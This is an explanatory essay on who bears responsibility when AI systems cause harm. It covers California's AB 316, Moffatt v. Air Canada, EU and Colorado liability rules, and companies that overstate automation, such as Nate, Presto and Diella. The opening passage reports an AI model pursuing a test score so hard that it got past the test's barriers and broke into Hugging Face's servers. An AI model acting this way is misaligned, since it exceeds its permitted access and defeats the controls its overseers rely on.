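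"Genie" describes the Hugging Face break-in better than "rogue", because the model was still pursuing the score that OpenAI had asked for. An engineer who expected rebellion would watch for an agent that abandons its task and would miss one that pursues it too far. But "genie" also implies that the model only took an ambiguous request literally, which makes the break-in sound more innocent than it was. The model also got past the barriers that OpenAI had put around the test.

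### What the public's blame can reveal

Killoran and Park (2026) argue in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article in the journal PNAS, that public anger at an AI system can be useful evidence. Writers who warn about scapegoating usually treat that anger as a mistake. Killoran and Park agree with them that an AI system cannot be responsible, since it lacks intention, moral understanding and the ability to make amends, and that saying "the algorithm made the decision" can protect executives and engineers.

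They object that the scapegoat theory stops there. It was developed for older software, where investigators could trace a fault to a particular bug. By treating blame as irrational, its supporters ignore what people are reporting when they blame a machine, such as a breach of trust or a harm that nobody has acknowledged. The theory also gives institutions little guidance on how to respond. Killoran and Park suggest sorting people's complaints about machines into three kinds.

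| Kind of blame | Typical complaint | Possible failure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "The system just did it" | People cannot see how the system works | Make it easier to understand |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | The system has taken over a decision that belongs to people | Restore their power to intervene |
| Condemnation | "The AI is unethical" | The outcome broke a moral or safety norm | Review the rules for using the system as well as the technology |

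Killoran and Park discuss a lawsuit in which families of patients who had died allege that the US health insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm, nH Predict, to deny care that doctors had approved. They say the company knew that 90% of these denials were wrong but relied on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth replies that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. If those reviewers complained that they could not overrule the algorithm, Killoran and Park would count that as a sign of diminished control. An investigator could then check how often reviewers departed from the algorithm's advice, which would also test UnitedHealth's defence.

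The three kinds of complaint are a reasonable guide to where to look first, but Killoran and Park offer no new data to show that each kind matches its supposed cause. People may also blame an AI because they read in a headline that it acted alone, in which case their anger reflects the headline more than what the system did.

### How much deployed agents do without people

Nobody has measured how often deployed agents do things that no one chose. Researchers have measured how much agents do without a person's involvement, and the most detailed figures come from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy. Anthropic timed Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it worked before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn was about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted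 longer than 45 minutes, though that figure then fell somewhat. The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users were also giving the agent more ambitious tasks or trusting it more. Time is a rough measure of autonomy, however, because a faster model can do the same unsupervised work in fewer minutes.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual actions by its customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% (about 8,000) appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement may be lower. Anthropic could not link the actions into whole sessions or always tell real actions from tests, so it could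 not see whether a series of harmless-looking steps had led to something nobody wanted.

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), came closer to measuring who made the choices. It used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and credit each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. Each prompt from a user led to about ten actions by Claude on average. A firm that calls such an agent "only a tool" therefore understates how much the agent typically decides.

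Those shares don't measure whether users would have approved of Claude's decisions or how much each one mattered. The refund shop paid out $40,000 after its model made one wrong choice about the policy. The study also excluded sessions that ran without a user taking part, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's use.

Staufer and colleagues compared 30 agents from many companies, using Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy. Chat assistants mostly operated at levels 1 to 3. Browser agents, which click through websites for the user, reached levels 4 and 5, and some gave the user no easy way to intervene before they finished. Businesses often design their own agents step by step and then let them run at levels 3 to 5, where a new email or a database change starts them with no person involved. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others ran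 autonomously with no documented way to stop them.

These findings come from public documents and developers' replies. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so a stop control that seems to be missing may exist but be undocumented. They found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety. They included only agents with at least level 2 autonomy, so the index cannot show how much autonomy agents generally have.

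The index does suggest how a responsibility gap could arise in ordinary business. HubSpot, a software company, lets its customers build agents on models from OpenAI. HubSpot cannot anticipate everything its customers will do with them, and the customers cannot inspect the model, so each lacks some of the knowledge needed to foresee a harm. But both know this, and could test the agent or limit its permissions before letting it run.

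The top level, like level 3, means different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Staufer and colleagues place some browser agents at the top level. Both can be right, because one scale in the compendium reserves "full autonomy" for a system that can perform all tasks without oversight, but a user may still be watching an agent at Feng and colleagues' level 5.

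The levels also describe what designers intend an agent to do without its user. The OpenAI model went beyond what its designers intended, so Hugging Face could not have foreseen this from the model's level. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates describing how autonomously an agent behaves. The body would have to test whether an agent stays within its limits when breaking them would help it finish the task, if the certificates are to cover cases like this one.

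## The view that law should assign responsibility whatever the machine did

A court can decide who must pay for a harm without determining how autonomous an AI system was. Employers already pay for much of the harm their employees do at work, even though employees make their own decisions. Supporters of this third view want the law to treat AI similarly, so that a firm gains nothing in court by showing that its system acted alone.

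Lawmakers can hold this view without believing that AI systems only do what people tell them. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 316* (2025), called AI systems tools and denied that they are "responsible actors". But the committee also described a system that was meant to win a boat-racing game and instead drove in circles collecting points, and it expected some future systems to do things that no owner wanted. It held that a lawsuit should settle which people or companies are responsible for any resulting harm, regardless of how independently the system acted.

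### California's AB 316

California wrote this view into law with Assembly Bill 316, which created *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a statute with three subsections. The bill passed its final votes by 78 to 0 and 38 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026.

Subsection (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. The committee understood this definition to include search engines and social media algorithms as well as the most advanced models. Since the definition covers every level of autonomy, a court doesn't have to rate the system's autonomy on a scale like Feng and colleagues' before applying the statute.

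Under subsection (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law firm Baker Botts says this covers the whole supply chain, from the company that trained the model to the business that deploys it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses noted in *AB 316* (2025) that state and local agencies that use AI are also exposed to liability.

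Subsection (c) preserves every other defence. A defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of another person or entity. Senators added these exceptions in September 2025, after TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce warned that courts might otherwise refuse to hear any evidence about how an AI system behaved.

If the makers in the refund case sued the shop for negligence, the shop could not avoid liability by arguing that its agent misread the returns policy on its own. It could argue that some of the customers would have got their money back anyway (causation), that the agent had read the policy correctly in thousands of test cases (foreseeability), or that the model's developer knew about the fault and kept quiet. The makers would point to the missing approval step and the weekly checks.

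TechNet also objected that the bill would create strict liability, or liability without fault. The committee replied that the bill did not change the grounds for liability. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on its navigation software. A car using the software meets a road closure, accelerates and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian wins by proving that the company's design or testing was careless, whatever the software "decided". If the testing had been thorough, the pedestrian might lose, even under the new law.

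### How part of the barred argument can return

Under the law as passed, a defendant can still argue that an AI system acted unforeseeably, although Assembly staff called this "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose" in their analysis. The Assembly's Judiciary Committee had used the same words months earlier, before senators added the exception for foreseeability.

A firm may not argue that it isn't liable because the AI acted autonomously, but it may argue that it wasn't negligent because no careful firm could have foreseen what the AI did. The difference is narrow, and the firm can support the permitted argument with much the same evidence, such as logs showing that nobody told the system to take the harmful step. The permitted argument is close to Matthias's argument about the lift.

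The permitted argument, that the firm could not have foreseen the harm, is harder to win because the firm has to show what it tested and what it knew. The firm is also usually responsible if the general kind of harm was foreseeable, as it was with Morris's worm. A shop that lets software pay out money can foresee that it might pay the wrong people.

Legal writers disagree about how much an AI system's unpredictability will protect against liability. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns that claimants may struggle to prove a developer negligent when an agent causes harm in a way that is hard to predict. Developers might also defend themselves by showing that they followed accepted professional practice, or by blaming a user who tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards. *Operational Agency* (2026) adds that autonomy makes it unclear what standard of care a firm should have met. By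 contrast, *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), which discusses lawyers who file invented citations, calls them "a foreseeable engineering risk" because they result from how language models work.

Both sides may be right about different failures. Invented citations are so well known that a lawyer can hardly claim to be surprised by one. The first agent to break out of a test and into another company's servers might have surprised a careful developer, but after the break-ins of summer 2026, developers would find it much harder to call another break-in unforeseeable. The defence that a failure was unforeseeable should therefore weaken as firms publish more of their incidents.

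Defendants could also try to blame the AI by arguing about causation. California's courts sometimes excuse a defendant if an independent event breaks the link between its carelessness and the harm, and legislators wanted to stop firms from treating an AI system's behaviour as that event. Subsection (c) nevertheless lets defendants present evidence about causation. Courts will probably limit this evidence to outside events and the acts of other people, since counting the AI's own behaviour would leave subsection (b) with almost no effect. For the same reason, the AI is unlikely to count as an "entity" whose fault a defendant can point to.

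The bar on the autonomy defence may not change the outcome of many cases. The Assembly's analysts wrote in September 2025 that no court had yet tested the defence. AI companies had relied on other defences, including free speech and the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have rejected the autonomy argument without the statute.

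### What Air Canada argued

Supporters of AB 316 relied heavily on one example of a firm blaming its AI, from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that Air Canada did not accept claims after travel.

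Moffatt bought an outbound ticket for 794.98 Canadian dollars and a return ticket for 845.38, and applied for the reduction within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Besides the usual elements of negligence, Moffatt had to show that the airline's statement was misleading and that relying on it was reasonable. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, found all of this proved. Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. Rivers ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

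Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and gave no reason. Rivers wrote in the decision, "In effect, Air Canada suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". Many accounts of the case attribute Rivers's phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, including a BBC article that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in *AB 316* (2025).

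Rivers was stating what Air Canada's argument implied. As the decision reports it, the argument had little to do with AI, since it would also have excused the airline for whatever its human staff told customers. The case is therefore a doubtful example of the autonomy defence, although it is the best known. It is better evidence that a court can assign responsibility without considering autonomy. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers didn't need to know, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

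### Rules in the European Union and Colorado

The European Union goes further than California in holding product makers liable. Its new Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability, so an injured person must prove only that a product was defective and caused the damage. The directive counts software as a product. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives the same date as the deadline for member states to put them into national law. If a country misses the deadline, people injured there may have to rely on its old rules, because a directive does not normally bind private companies until it becomes national law.

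Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) explains that a manufacturer may be liable under the directive if a machine that keeps learning develops unexpected harmful behaviour. In general, though, manufacturers keep a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so unpredictability can still excuse some of them. The directive covers only certain losses, mainly injury, damage to property and lost personal data, so it would not help the makers in the refund case, who lost only money.

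A second European law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue careless users of AI as well as manufacturers. According to the Council of the EU, it would have set common rules on disclosing information and on the burden of proof in claims that a person's fault led an AI system to cause damage. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A patient suing a hospital for misusing a diagnostic program must therefore rely on national law, and may have to find out alone how the program works.

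Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers a smaller set of cases, in which automated technology materially influences an important decision, such as whether to hire someone or give them a loan. In discrimination cases of this kind, courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the technology in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither can use a contract to pass liability for its own discrimination to the other. Using the technology is also no defence to any other legal duty, a rule much like AB 316's.

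The governor signed the Colorado law in May 2026 to replace a stricter one from 2024. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Polk (2026) notes that this depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time. The Federal Trade Commission has suggested that federal law may override it, according to Arnold & Porter (2026).

### Whether an AI system could itself be liable

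All these rules assume that an AI system cannot be a defendant. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. Companies are already legal persons, although they have no minds or feelings of their own. A victim could sue the robot without working out which of several firms had been careless, and compensation would come from the robot's own insurance or a fund. This would be most useful in a responsibility gap.

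Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017), in *Of, for, and by the People*, accept that lawmakers could make a machine a legal person but argue that they should not. Owners and manufacturers could shield themselves by letting a machine with no money take the liability for what they had built. A company is different because real people run it and stand to lose when it has to pay. If the refund agent were a legal person with $5,000 in its account, the makers could lose $35,000 while the shop kept everything it had saved by using the agent.

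Compulsory insurance would cover that shortfall, but lawmakers could just as easily require the shop to carry insurance. They could also make the shop strictly liable when nobody is at fault. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a proposal of that kind for fully autonomous machines and remarks that losses nobody can predict or avoid are an old problem in law. The case for electronic persons is therefore weak as long as a person or firm can be held liable for each system.

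Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would do the same. In explaining the reason for AB 316, California's Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the legal scholar Michael Duffy's warning that AI personhood could let those who profit from AI avoid paying for its harms. Denying personhood removes that way of avoiding payment, but a court still has to decide which person or firm pays, and how much.

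### Dividing the damages

In a study of AI and liability, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain several rules American courts use to divide a loss, including some for cases where the victim was partly to blame. Under comparative negligence, the court reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. Under contributory negligence, which only a few states still use, a victim with any share of the fault gets nothing. Many states use a compromise, in which victims get nothing only if their share reaches about half.

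When there is more than one defendant, several liability makes each pay only for its own share. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full amount from any one defendant, who must then try to recover the others' shares. Some states let the victim collect the full amount only from a defendant with more than half of the fault.

Suppose the makers sue both the shop and the model's developer over the $40,000 of wrong refunds. The court finds the shop 70% at fault and the developer 20%. It gives the makers the other 10%, because they ignored emails showing an unusual number of refunds. (In practice, the makers might struggle to sue the developer at all, since courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties who never dealt with each other.)

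| Rule | If both defendants can pay | If the shop is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | Makers get nothing | Makers get nothing |
| Comparative negligence with several liability | $36,000: $28,000 from the shop and $8,000 from the developer | $8,000 |
| Comparative negligence with joint and several liability only above 50% fault | $36,000 | $8,000, because the developer's share is too small |
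| Comparative negligence with full joint and several liability | $36,000, from either or both | $36,000, all from the developer |

The agent has no share in this division, even though it made the mistake, so jurors who blame it must assign that blame to someone else. Under comparative negligence, every ten percentage points they shift to the makers would cost the makers $4,000. Nguyen and colleagues found in an experiment that mock jurors often shifted such blame to the victim or the user.

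Treating the agent like an employee could prevent this, because its whole share would go to the shop. But the Assembly committee foresaw that the owner of a "rogue" AI might argue that the system had gone beyond its duties, since employers are generally not liable for what employees do outside their jobs. A firm would then have a reason to exaggerate its system's independence again, unless a law like AB 316 stopped it.

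Nguyen and colleagues instead propose joint and several liability for everyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. The new European directive applies the same rule when more than one business is liable for a defective product. The rule would protect the makers if the shop went bankrupt, but not if jurors shifted the agent's share of the blame to the makers.

### Small users and disputes outside the courts

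The strongest objection to these rules is that they may hold people liable who had little control over the system. AB 316 applies equally to a small shop that rents an agent and the company that trained the model, and Baker Botts notes that the shop loses the autonomy defence even if it could see little of how the model worked. If the developer went bankrupt, joint and several liability would make the shop pay the full $36,000, which is $8,000 more than its share. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their proposal could burden small firms and slow them down, but think the stronger incentive to prevent harm is worth it.

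A small firm can still defend itself by showing that it was careful, but it may need records of its tests, the system's actions and the staff's checks. Baker Botts says many organisations do not keep such records. Large companies can produce them more easily and can negotiate better contracts with their suppliers. Colorado's ban on shifting liability by contract gives small deployers some protection, but only in discrimination cases.

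These laws also govern only what a defendant can argue in court. The refund shop could tell reporters that its AI had "gone rogue" and never mention the approval step. If nobody sued, the public might hear only that explanation, and AB 316 would give no one a reason to correct it.

A Californian rule about civil claims also has little effect on military uses. It does not determine how commanders use autonomous weapons, and US law generally protects the federal government from claims for damages over combat in wartime, so an injured civilian may never get to a court where such a rule would matter.

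AB 316 also does little when a company says that AI made its workers unnecessary, because the company is explaining a business decision, usually a lawful one, rather than defending itself against a claim that its AI caused harm. Another Californian law, reported by Hale (2026) in *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, comes closer to addressing the problem. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that the act forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone, and requires a person to corroborate the system's output if they rely on it primarily. But the act regulates how an employer makes the decision, not what it tells the public about the reason. A company that engaged in AI washing over job cuts would break neither law, though it might face a fraud case if it misled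 investors.

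## Products and public offices said to be run by AI

Companies that sell AI products have a reason to exaggerate how autonomous those products are. Software can serve ten times as many customers without ten times as many staff, so investors value an app that shops by itself far more than a call centre that does the same job. In some of the cases below, people secretly did work that a company credited to its AI. In others, the public came to believe that hidden workers were doing the AI's job, but the workers were doing a different job or the company had never hidden them.

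### Nate's purchases by hand

Nate was a shopping app. When a user tapped once to buy an item from an online shop, the app would supposedly choose the size, fill in the address and payment details, and place the order. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI did all this "without human intervention". The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2025), alleges in a civil complaint that Saniger raised over $42 million by misleading investors.

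In February 2020, an employee of an investment fund asked Saniger how often a human had to get involved. He replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and over 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. According to the SEC, people were placing virtually every order by hand at the time, and many were contract workers in the Philippines. In June 2021, as a second round of fundraising closed, a Nate employee messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". If the allegations are true, this is an extreme case of "fauxtomation".

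The investor had no way to check the answer. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes an internal dashboard that displayed the automation rate. Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and told staff the figure was a trade secret. A successful test purchase didn't show that the app had automated the order either. The SEC alleges that engineers stood by during demonstrations to complete the orders, and that they had a "VIP" list of investors whose later purchases needed quick attention.

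Nate did try to build what it was selling. It acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists, but the resulting system never completed purchases reliably. In autumn 2021 it added "bots", simpler programs that work only on websites they have been set up for, which began to handle a significant share of orders. Saniger had told investors that bots crash whenever a shop changes its pages. So according to the government, Nate's claim to automate purchases became partly true, but it still wasn't using AI to do so as it had claimed.

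A news article in June 2022 cast doubt on Nate's technology, and the company failed to raise more money. It closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly all the money they had put in. Prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025. He pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold restaurants Presto Voice, a system that took orders at the drive-through, and told investors that it eliminated human order taking. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), a settled order that Presto accepted without admitting or denying the findings, explains how the system worked.

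Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in use ran on another company's technology, although Presto called it "our technology". The first version that Presto built itself used speech recognition to turn the driver's words into text. A worker in a country such as the Philippines or India then had to read the text and enter the order, because the system could not process it alone. The system then turned the confirmation into speech for the driver.

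The best-known figure from the case, that over 70% of orders needed human help, makes the product look better than it was. It applied only to a more advanced version, which Presto began testing at a few restaurants in June 2023. At most restaurants, every order needed human help. Presto published the 70% figure in November 2023, after learning that the SEC was investigating. Four weeks later, it explained what the figure covered.

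Presto had also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, which counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. If staff at a restaurant with the original version stepped in on 50 of 1,000 orders, Presto's method would give a rate of 95%, even though workers abroad had entered all 1,000. Several executives saw the problem, and one complained in January 2023 that Presto was quoting this sort of figure to investors when the AI was "doing NONE of the work".

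The SEC ordered Presto not to break the rules again but did not fine it, after considering the company's poor finances and the corrections it had made. Restaurant Dive reported that Presto later announced a version with no remote workers, in which restaurant staff take over any order the AI can't complete.

### Just Walk Out

Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops have no tills. Cameras and sensors record what shoppers take, and a receipt arrives by email after they leave. The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* (2024) recounts the outlet's May 2023 report that Amazon had employed over 1,000 people in India whose jobs included labelling video to train the system and double-checking some purchases. Few readers noticed the story until it went viral almost a year later. By then, some versions claimed that Amazon had simply moved the cashiers' work to India,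 where people watched shoppers on camera.

Amazon called such reports "erroneous", according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon hits back at media reports*. It accepted that staff labelled video, as they do for most AI systems. Staff might also validate "a small minority" of shopping visits when the cameras left doubt, it said in a statement quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon’s checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review*. An Amazon executive said claims of extensive human intervention had "no factual basis", according to Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn’t Killing Just Walk Out*.

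The Information's figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that only a small minority of sales needed human review. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* repeats The Information's finding that in mid-2022 the system needed about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50. Both accounts could be right if the number fell sharply over the next two years, or if many of the reviews only produced training data and did not affect what shoppers paid.

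Amazon took the system out of many of its own grocery shops in 2024, saying that people doing a large shop wanted to see a running total. It kept licensing the system to other retailers. The dispute over the human reviewers is still unsettled.

### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, sold custom apps and promoted an AI project manager called Natasha. Soon after the company became insolvent in May 2025, news sites and social media users repeated the claim that its AI had really been 700 engineers in India.

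The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”* corrects a claim the newsletter had itself published. Former employees told the newsletter that about 15 engineers had built a working code generator on top of commercial language models. Builder.ai did use 500 to 1,000 outsourced developers in India, Vietnam, Romania and elsewhere, but they were building apps for its customers, not pretending to be software. The Financial Times traced the viral claim to a post on X by someone with no record of reporting.

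Former employees have a reason to deny that their work was fake, since the rumour could damage their careers. But Builder.ai's own marketing supports them on the main point. In an undated brochure, *Putting the AI into Builder.ai*, the company advertised a "network of exceptionally talented human developers" and said its software filled in 40% of the code. The Wall Street Journal made an earlier and more credible accusation in 2019, when it reported that the company, then called Engineer.ai, had exaggerated how much of its app-building was done by AI.

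Builder.ai's collapse was about its finances. Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025) reports that the company forecast $220 million in sales for 2024 and made about $50 million. Combs (2025) reports that federal prosecutors in Manhattan subpoenaed some current and former staff days before the company declared insolvency. In India, investigators have filed a criminal complaint against the founder over money allegedly taken from a defunct electronics manufacturer, a matter unrelated to Natasha (Crosby (2026), in *UK Builder.ai Founder Charged In India Over Siphoned Funds*). An investor who believed the viral story would have learned to look for hidden engineers, but needed to check the sales figures.

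### Remotely operated robots and robotaxis

Demonstrations of humanoid robots raise the same doubt as Nate's test purchases, because viewers can't tell from a robot's movements whether a person is controlling it. At a Tesla event in October 2024, the company's Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests. People controlled much of this remotely, and at least one of them, speaking through a robot, admitted it to a guest who asked. The robot maker 1X was more open a year later, when it began taking orders for a household robot called NEO at $20,000. It told buyers that an employee could guide the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned, which let them decide whether to accept a stranger seeing inside their homes. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO, an employee operated it throughout.

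Robotaxis drive themselves, but every operator has remote staff to help when a car gets stuck. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their cars need this help. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to answer.

Waymo, one of the seven, had told a Senate hearing that some of its remote staff were in the Philippines, and many people thought this meant that workers there were driving the cars. In its reply to Markey, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published with the other companies' letters, Waymo denied having any remote drivers. The car sends a question to a remote worker, who usually answers within seconds, and the car's software determines whether to use the answer.

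Waymo's own figures support the denial. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that about 70 of these workers are on duty at any time, which comes to 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid trips a week, so workers could have spent at most 1 minute and 46 seconds on the average trip, far too little to drive the cars. But if each question takes ten seconds, workers could still answer ten on every trip, so the figures don't show that the cars rarely need help.

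Advice from remote workers can also cause mistakes. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Waymo's software could have rejected the information but did not.

Tesla gives its remote staff more control. It told Markey that they may drive a car as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. In July 2025 a remote operator drove a stuck car over a kerb and into a metal fence, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade. Both cars had a safety monitor in the driver's seat and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Electrek (2026) reported a third such crash, in Houston. Remote operators were driving in all three crashes, so it would be wrong to count them as crashes by self-driving software, though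 the software had got stuck first.

### Enforcement in the United States

US authorities have mostly treated false claims of autonomy as ordinary fraud. *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, compares the AI cases with the Theranos case, in which the company claimed its own device could run a wide range of blood tests while running most of them on other companies' machines.

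The two investment advisers that the SEC charged in 2024 paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000. The former head of Kubient, an advertising technology firm, got a year and a day in prison after inventing results for an AI product that was supposed to detect fake views of adverts. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, acted against DoNotPay, a firm that had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

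Two cases from 2026 show how loosely people now use the label "AI fraud", since only the second concerns what an AI was supposed to do. In April, prosecutors unsealed charges against two former executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI-driven education software. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes the alleged misconduct as conventional accounting and securities fraud. In May, the SEC (2026) sued a Texas man who allegedly raised $12.3 million from about 150 investors, partly by promising that his AI bots would trade cryptocurrency.

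Most of the SEC's cases have ended in settlements, so no court has had to decide how much exaggeration the law allows. Quinn Emanuel expects Saniger's case to be the first real test, because he is fighting the charges. The judge set a status conference for 5 November 2026, which makes a trial before 2027 unlikely. A conviction would clearly apply to a founder who reports 93% when the true figure is zero, but it would do less to settle the Amazon dispute, where the company used words like "small minority" and gave no number.

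These cases also mainly protect investors. Nate's customers received what they ordered whether a person or software placed the order, though they might have objected to a stranger handling their details. Securities law does not cover governments that exaggerate what an AI does, because government ministries do not sell shares.

### Albania's minister Diella

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as a member of the cabinet. Diella had been in use since January as an assistant on the government's online services portal, where it helped people obtain official documents. Its new role was in public procurement, the awarding of government contracts, which has a long history of corruption in Albania. Rama said decisions on tenders would pass from the ministries to Diella step by step, and that the process would become completely free of corruption.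 Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional.

There is little evidence that Diella decides anything. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so the legal authority stayed with a person. When Rama announced the appointment, the government did not explain what human oversight there would be or name a contract that Diella had awarded. Diella had demonstrably done only one thing, which was to help people use a website. The title of minister suggests that a plan meant to happen "step by step" has already been carried out.

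Even if an AI system did score the bids, people would still make important choices. For example, an official could write a tender for office computers that requires five years' experience with a product only one supplier has ever sold. The AI could score every bid correctly and still give that supplier the contract. To know whether Diella had made tenders fairer, an investigator would need to know who wrote the requirements, who set the scoring rules and who could change them.

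In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors had the director and deputy director of the agency that runs Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and the case is not evidence that anyone tampered with Diella. Still, Rama's argument that a machine can't be bribed is of limited use if the people in charge of the machine can be.

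Diella has the face of the actor Anila Bisha. In early 2026 Bisha sued the government over the use of her image and voice, saying she had agreed to their use for an assistant on the services portal but not for a minister.

### AI directors and chief executives

Companies have made similar appointments. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had put an algorithm called VITAL on its board. Software can't legally be a director in Hong Kong, and a partner in the firm later described VITAL as an observer. But the human directors had agreed not to invest in a company unless VITAL's analysis supported the decision, which effectively gave it a veto that they could take back.

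The Chinese games company NetDragon named an AI called Tang Yu as the rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary in 2022. In the announcement, the company described Tang Yu as a data hub and analytical tool that would support decisions. Most large companies have software like that and don't call it the chief executive. VITAL's title was the less misleading of the two, since there was at least a rule that tied the directors to its analysis. (Some firms now list AI "employees" on their organisation charts, which may affect whom people blame for mistakes.)

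Such titles have a reasonable defence. A leader who names an AI minister for procurement tells officials and voters that procurement is a priority, and makes a promise that opponents can later hold against the government. Diella brought worldwide attention to procurement, which rarely makes the news. Governments often announce targets before they know how to meet them, and few people consider this lying.

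The defence works best if the leader makes clear that the title stands for a goal. Builder.ai did this in its brochure by listing future features as steps towards "total automation". Saniger, by contrast, allegedly described the product he hoped to build as the one he already had. A goal also needs a date and a measure, such as the share of tenders that Diella will score by the end of next year, so that voters can tell whether the government has kept its promise.

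An AI minister could also become a case of agency laundering if officials responded to a losing bidder's complaint by saying that Diella had decided. Albania's decree offers some protection because it names the person who has to answer.

### Disclosures that would settle these cases

The most useful figure is the share of tasks that a system completes with no person involved, including contractors. Suppose the refund shop settles 10,000 requests in a month. The agent handles 6,000 alone, the shop's staff approve 500, and contractors check the other 3,500, so the share is 60%. If the shop left out the contractors, as Presto left out its workers abroad, it could report 95%.

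The shop should also say whether its contractors check refunds before or after the money goes out. The figure needs a date and a product version. Amazon would settle most of the argument about Just Walk Out if it published, for each year since 2022, the share of purchases that a person checked before the customer was charged.

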